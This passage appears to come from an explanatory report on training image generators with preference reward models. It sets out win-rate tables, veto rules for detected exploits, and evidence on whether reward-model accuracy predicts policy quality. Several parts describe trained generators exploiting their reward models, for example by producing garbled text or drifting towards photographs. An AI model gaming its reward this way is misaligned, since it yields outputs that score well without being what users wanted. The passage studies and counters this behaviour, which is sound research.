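Here, s is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. If a detector finds an exploit, a positive z_appeal becomes zero and a negative one is unchanged. An image with an appeal score of 1.5 therefore gets nothing for appeal if it contains garbled text. Avoiding the exploit earns no bonus, so the generator can't increase its reward just by satisfying the detector.

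### What each addition contributed

The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's. In each case, either the Arena reward model or PickScore measured overall appeal. The second row shows results for an earlier method that the researchers retrained on the same prompts.

| Reward | Gemini judge, Arena | Gemini judge, PickScore | GPT-5.4 judge, Arena | GPT-5.4 judge, PickScore |
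|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| With requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| With unwanted content as well | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| With vetoes for exploits as well | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

A score for whether images contain the requested content could not replace the preference votes. A generator trained only on that score won 36.6% of comparisons, and its images lost detail. An existing recipe that combined PickScore with several other automatic rewards won 29.0%, so adding more rewards doesn't help by itself.

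The last row comes from averaging the trained weights of two generators, one with vetoes and one without. The vetoes made little difference on their own, but the two generators often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the other on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts.

Ban and colleagues also compared their design choices with simpler versions, again using the Gemini judge:

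| Simpler version → version used | Arena | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Check unwanted content on all prompts → only on strict ones | 60.5% → 64.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% |
| Apply vetoes to all prompts → only where the exploit is a fault | 55.9% → 63.5% | 57.0% → 57.1% |
| Add the detector's result to the reward → use it as a veto | 52.6% → 63.5% | 41.9% → 57.1% |
| Average two checkpoints from one run → from two different runs | 64.4% → 66.0% | 56.1% → 62.6% |

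Turning the detectors into another source of reward did the most damage. With PickScore, the resulting generator was worse than the original.

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and the researchers ran each version only once. They also reported the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts as this comparison, which biases the win rates upward. On 791 prompts from another source, the win rate was 52.7% for appeal only, 55.6% with requested content and 56.3% with unwanted content. Only the averaged generator clearly did better, at 60.1%.

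The results for a second generator, Ideogram-4, are stronger evidence against relying on the votes alone. When trained for appeal with the Arena reward model, it won 26.6% of comparisons with its original version. Adding a reward for including requested content raised this to 40.1%, and adding one for avoiding unwanted content raised it to 55.3%. All three trained versions were also rewarded for rendering text correctly.

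The number of votes still mattered when the finer scores were in place. The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev with all three scores, using copies of the reward model from different points in its training:

| Votes the reward model had seen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Increasing the votes from 10,000 to 5.6 million added 10.5 points, while adding the two content scores to the full reward model added 13.5. With the content scores, 10,000 votes produced a generator at least as good as the one produced by 5.6 million votes without them. The table probably exaggerates the benefit of more votes, because the 10,000-vote copy had received only about ten training updates. Training it longer on the same votes might have improved it.

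The measured value of the Arena votes also depends on the judge. Gemini favoured the generators trained with the Arena reward model, but GPT-5.4 mostly favoured those trained with PickScore, which learned from a dataset about a tenth as large.

People also compared some of the finished models on Arena's public leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev rose by 69 Elo points, which means people would prefer the averaged generator to the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, equivalent to a 53% preference rate, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. These votes support the complete method, but the leaderboard did not include a generator trained for appeal alone.

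### Does preference accuracy predict the trained policy?

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out pairs can differ in usefulness. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, each reward model selected one, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers on three tests. MM-Vet covers knowledge and visual reasoning, LLaVA-Bench covers helpfulness, and MMHal-V covers hallucination.

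| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 79.3% | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 100.0% | 53.9% | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 71.3% | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

The reward models trained on VLFeedback and RLHF-V were equally accurate on their own data, but one raised the MM-Vet score by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.5. Accuracy on other datasets predicted MM-Vet results better, but not reliably, since the POVID model did better on MM-Vet than the RLHF-V model. Reweighting the RLHF-V pairs to counter text shortcuts raised that model's MM-Vet score to 44.5.

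Earlier work on text also found that a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the performance of the policy trained with it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) observed only a weak positive relationship in a synthetic setting, where reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several such findings and concludes that accuracy alone is an insufficient measure, because the spread of a reward model's scores also matters.

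Benchmark scores better predict a reward model's performance in use when the model only selects among finished outputs. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a text benchmark, strongly predicted how well reward models would pick the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family also mattered.

Hu and colleagues found the same for images. They had seven AI judges each choose the best of eight outputs on four tasks, and the judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the outputs they chose. When GPT-5 chose the outputs, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench. With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.97, but the pattern held for every task and for both models tested on each task, which is reassuring.

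That experiment did not train a policy. When the reward model only chooses among eight outputs, it scores familiar kinds of images, but reinforcement learning can lead a generator to produce images unlike any in the test. The reward model's accuracy before reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict how it will score those images.

A reward model with low accuracy can still be useful. On the benchmark's image-generation pairs, PickScore was right 58.6% of the time, HPSv3 60.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. These pairs are difficult because the researchers removed those on which nine AI judges were nearly unanimous. Yet a version of FLUX.2-dev trained with PickScore and the content scores won 62.6% of comparisons. Newer reward models are more accurate, and *RubricRM* (2026) reports 72.0% on the same task.

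A better test would compare outputs from the same generator, as reinforcement learning does. These pairs are harder to judge. Hu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of them, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different generators.

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) goes further in this direction with 2,251 pairs of edited images. Most come from running six editing models with the same kind of randomness that reinforcement learning uses to explore. These pairs resemble the outputs of a policy early in training, before it has learned to exploit the reward model. But Ban and colleagues found the garbled text and the drift towards photographs only by looking at the outputs of a trained generator.
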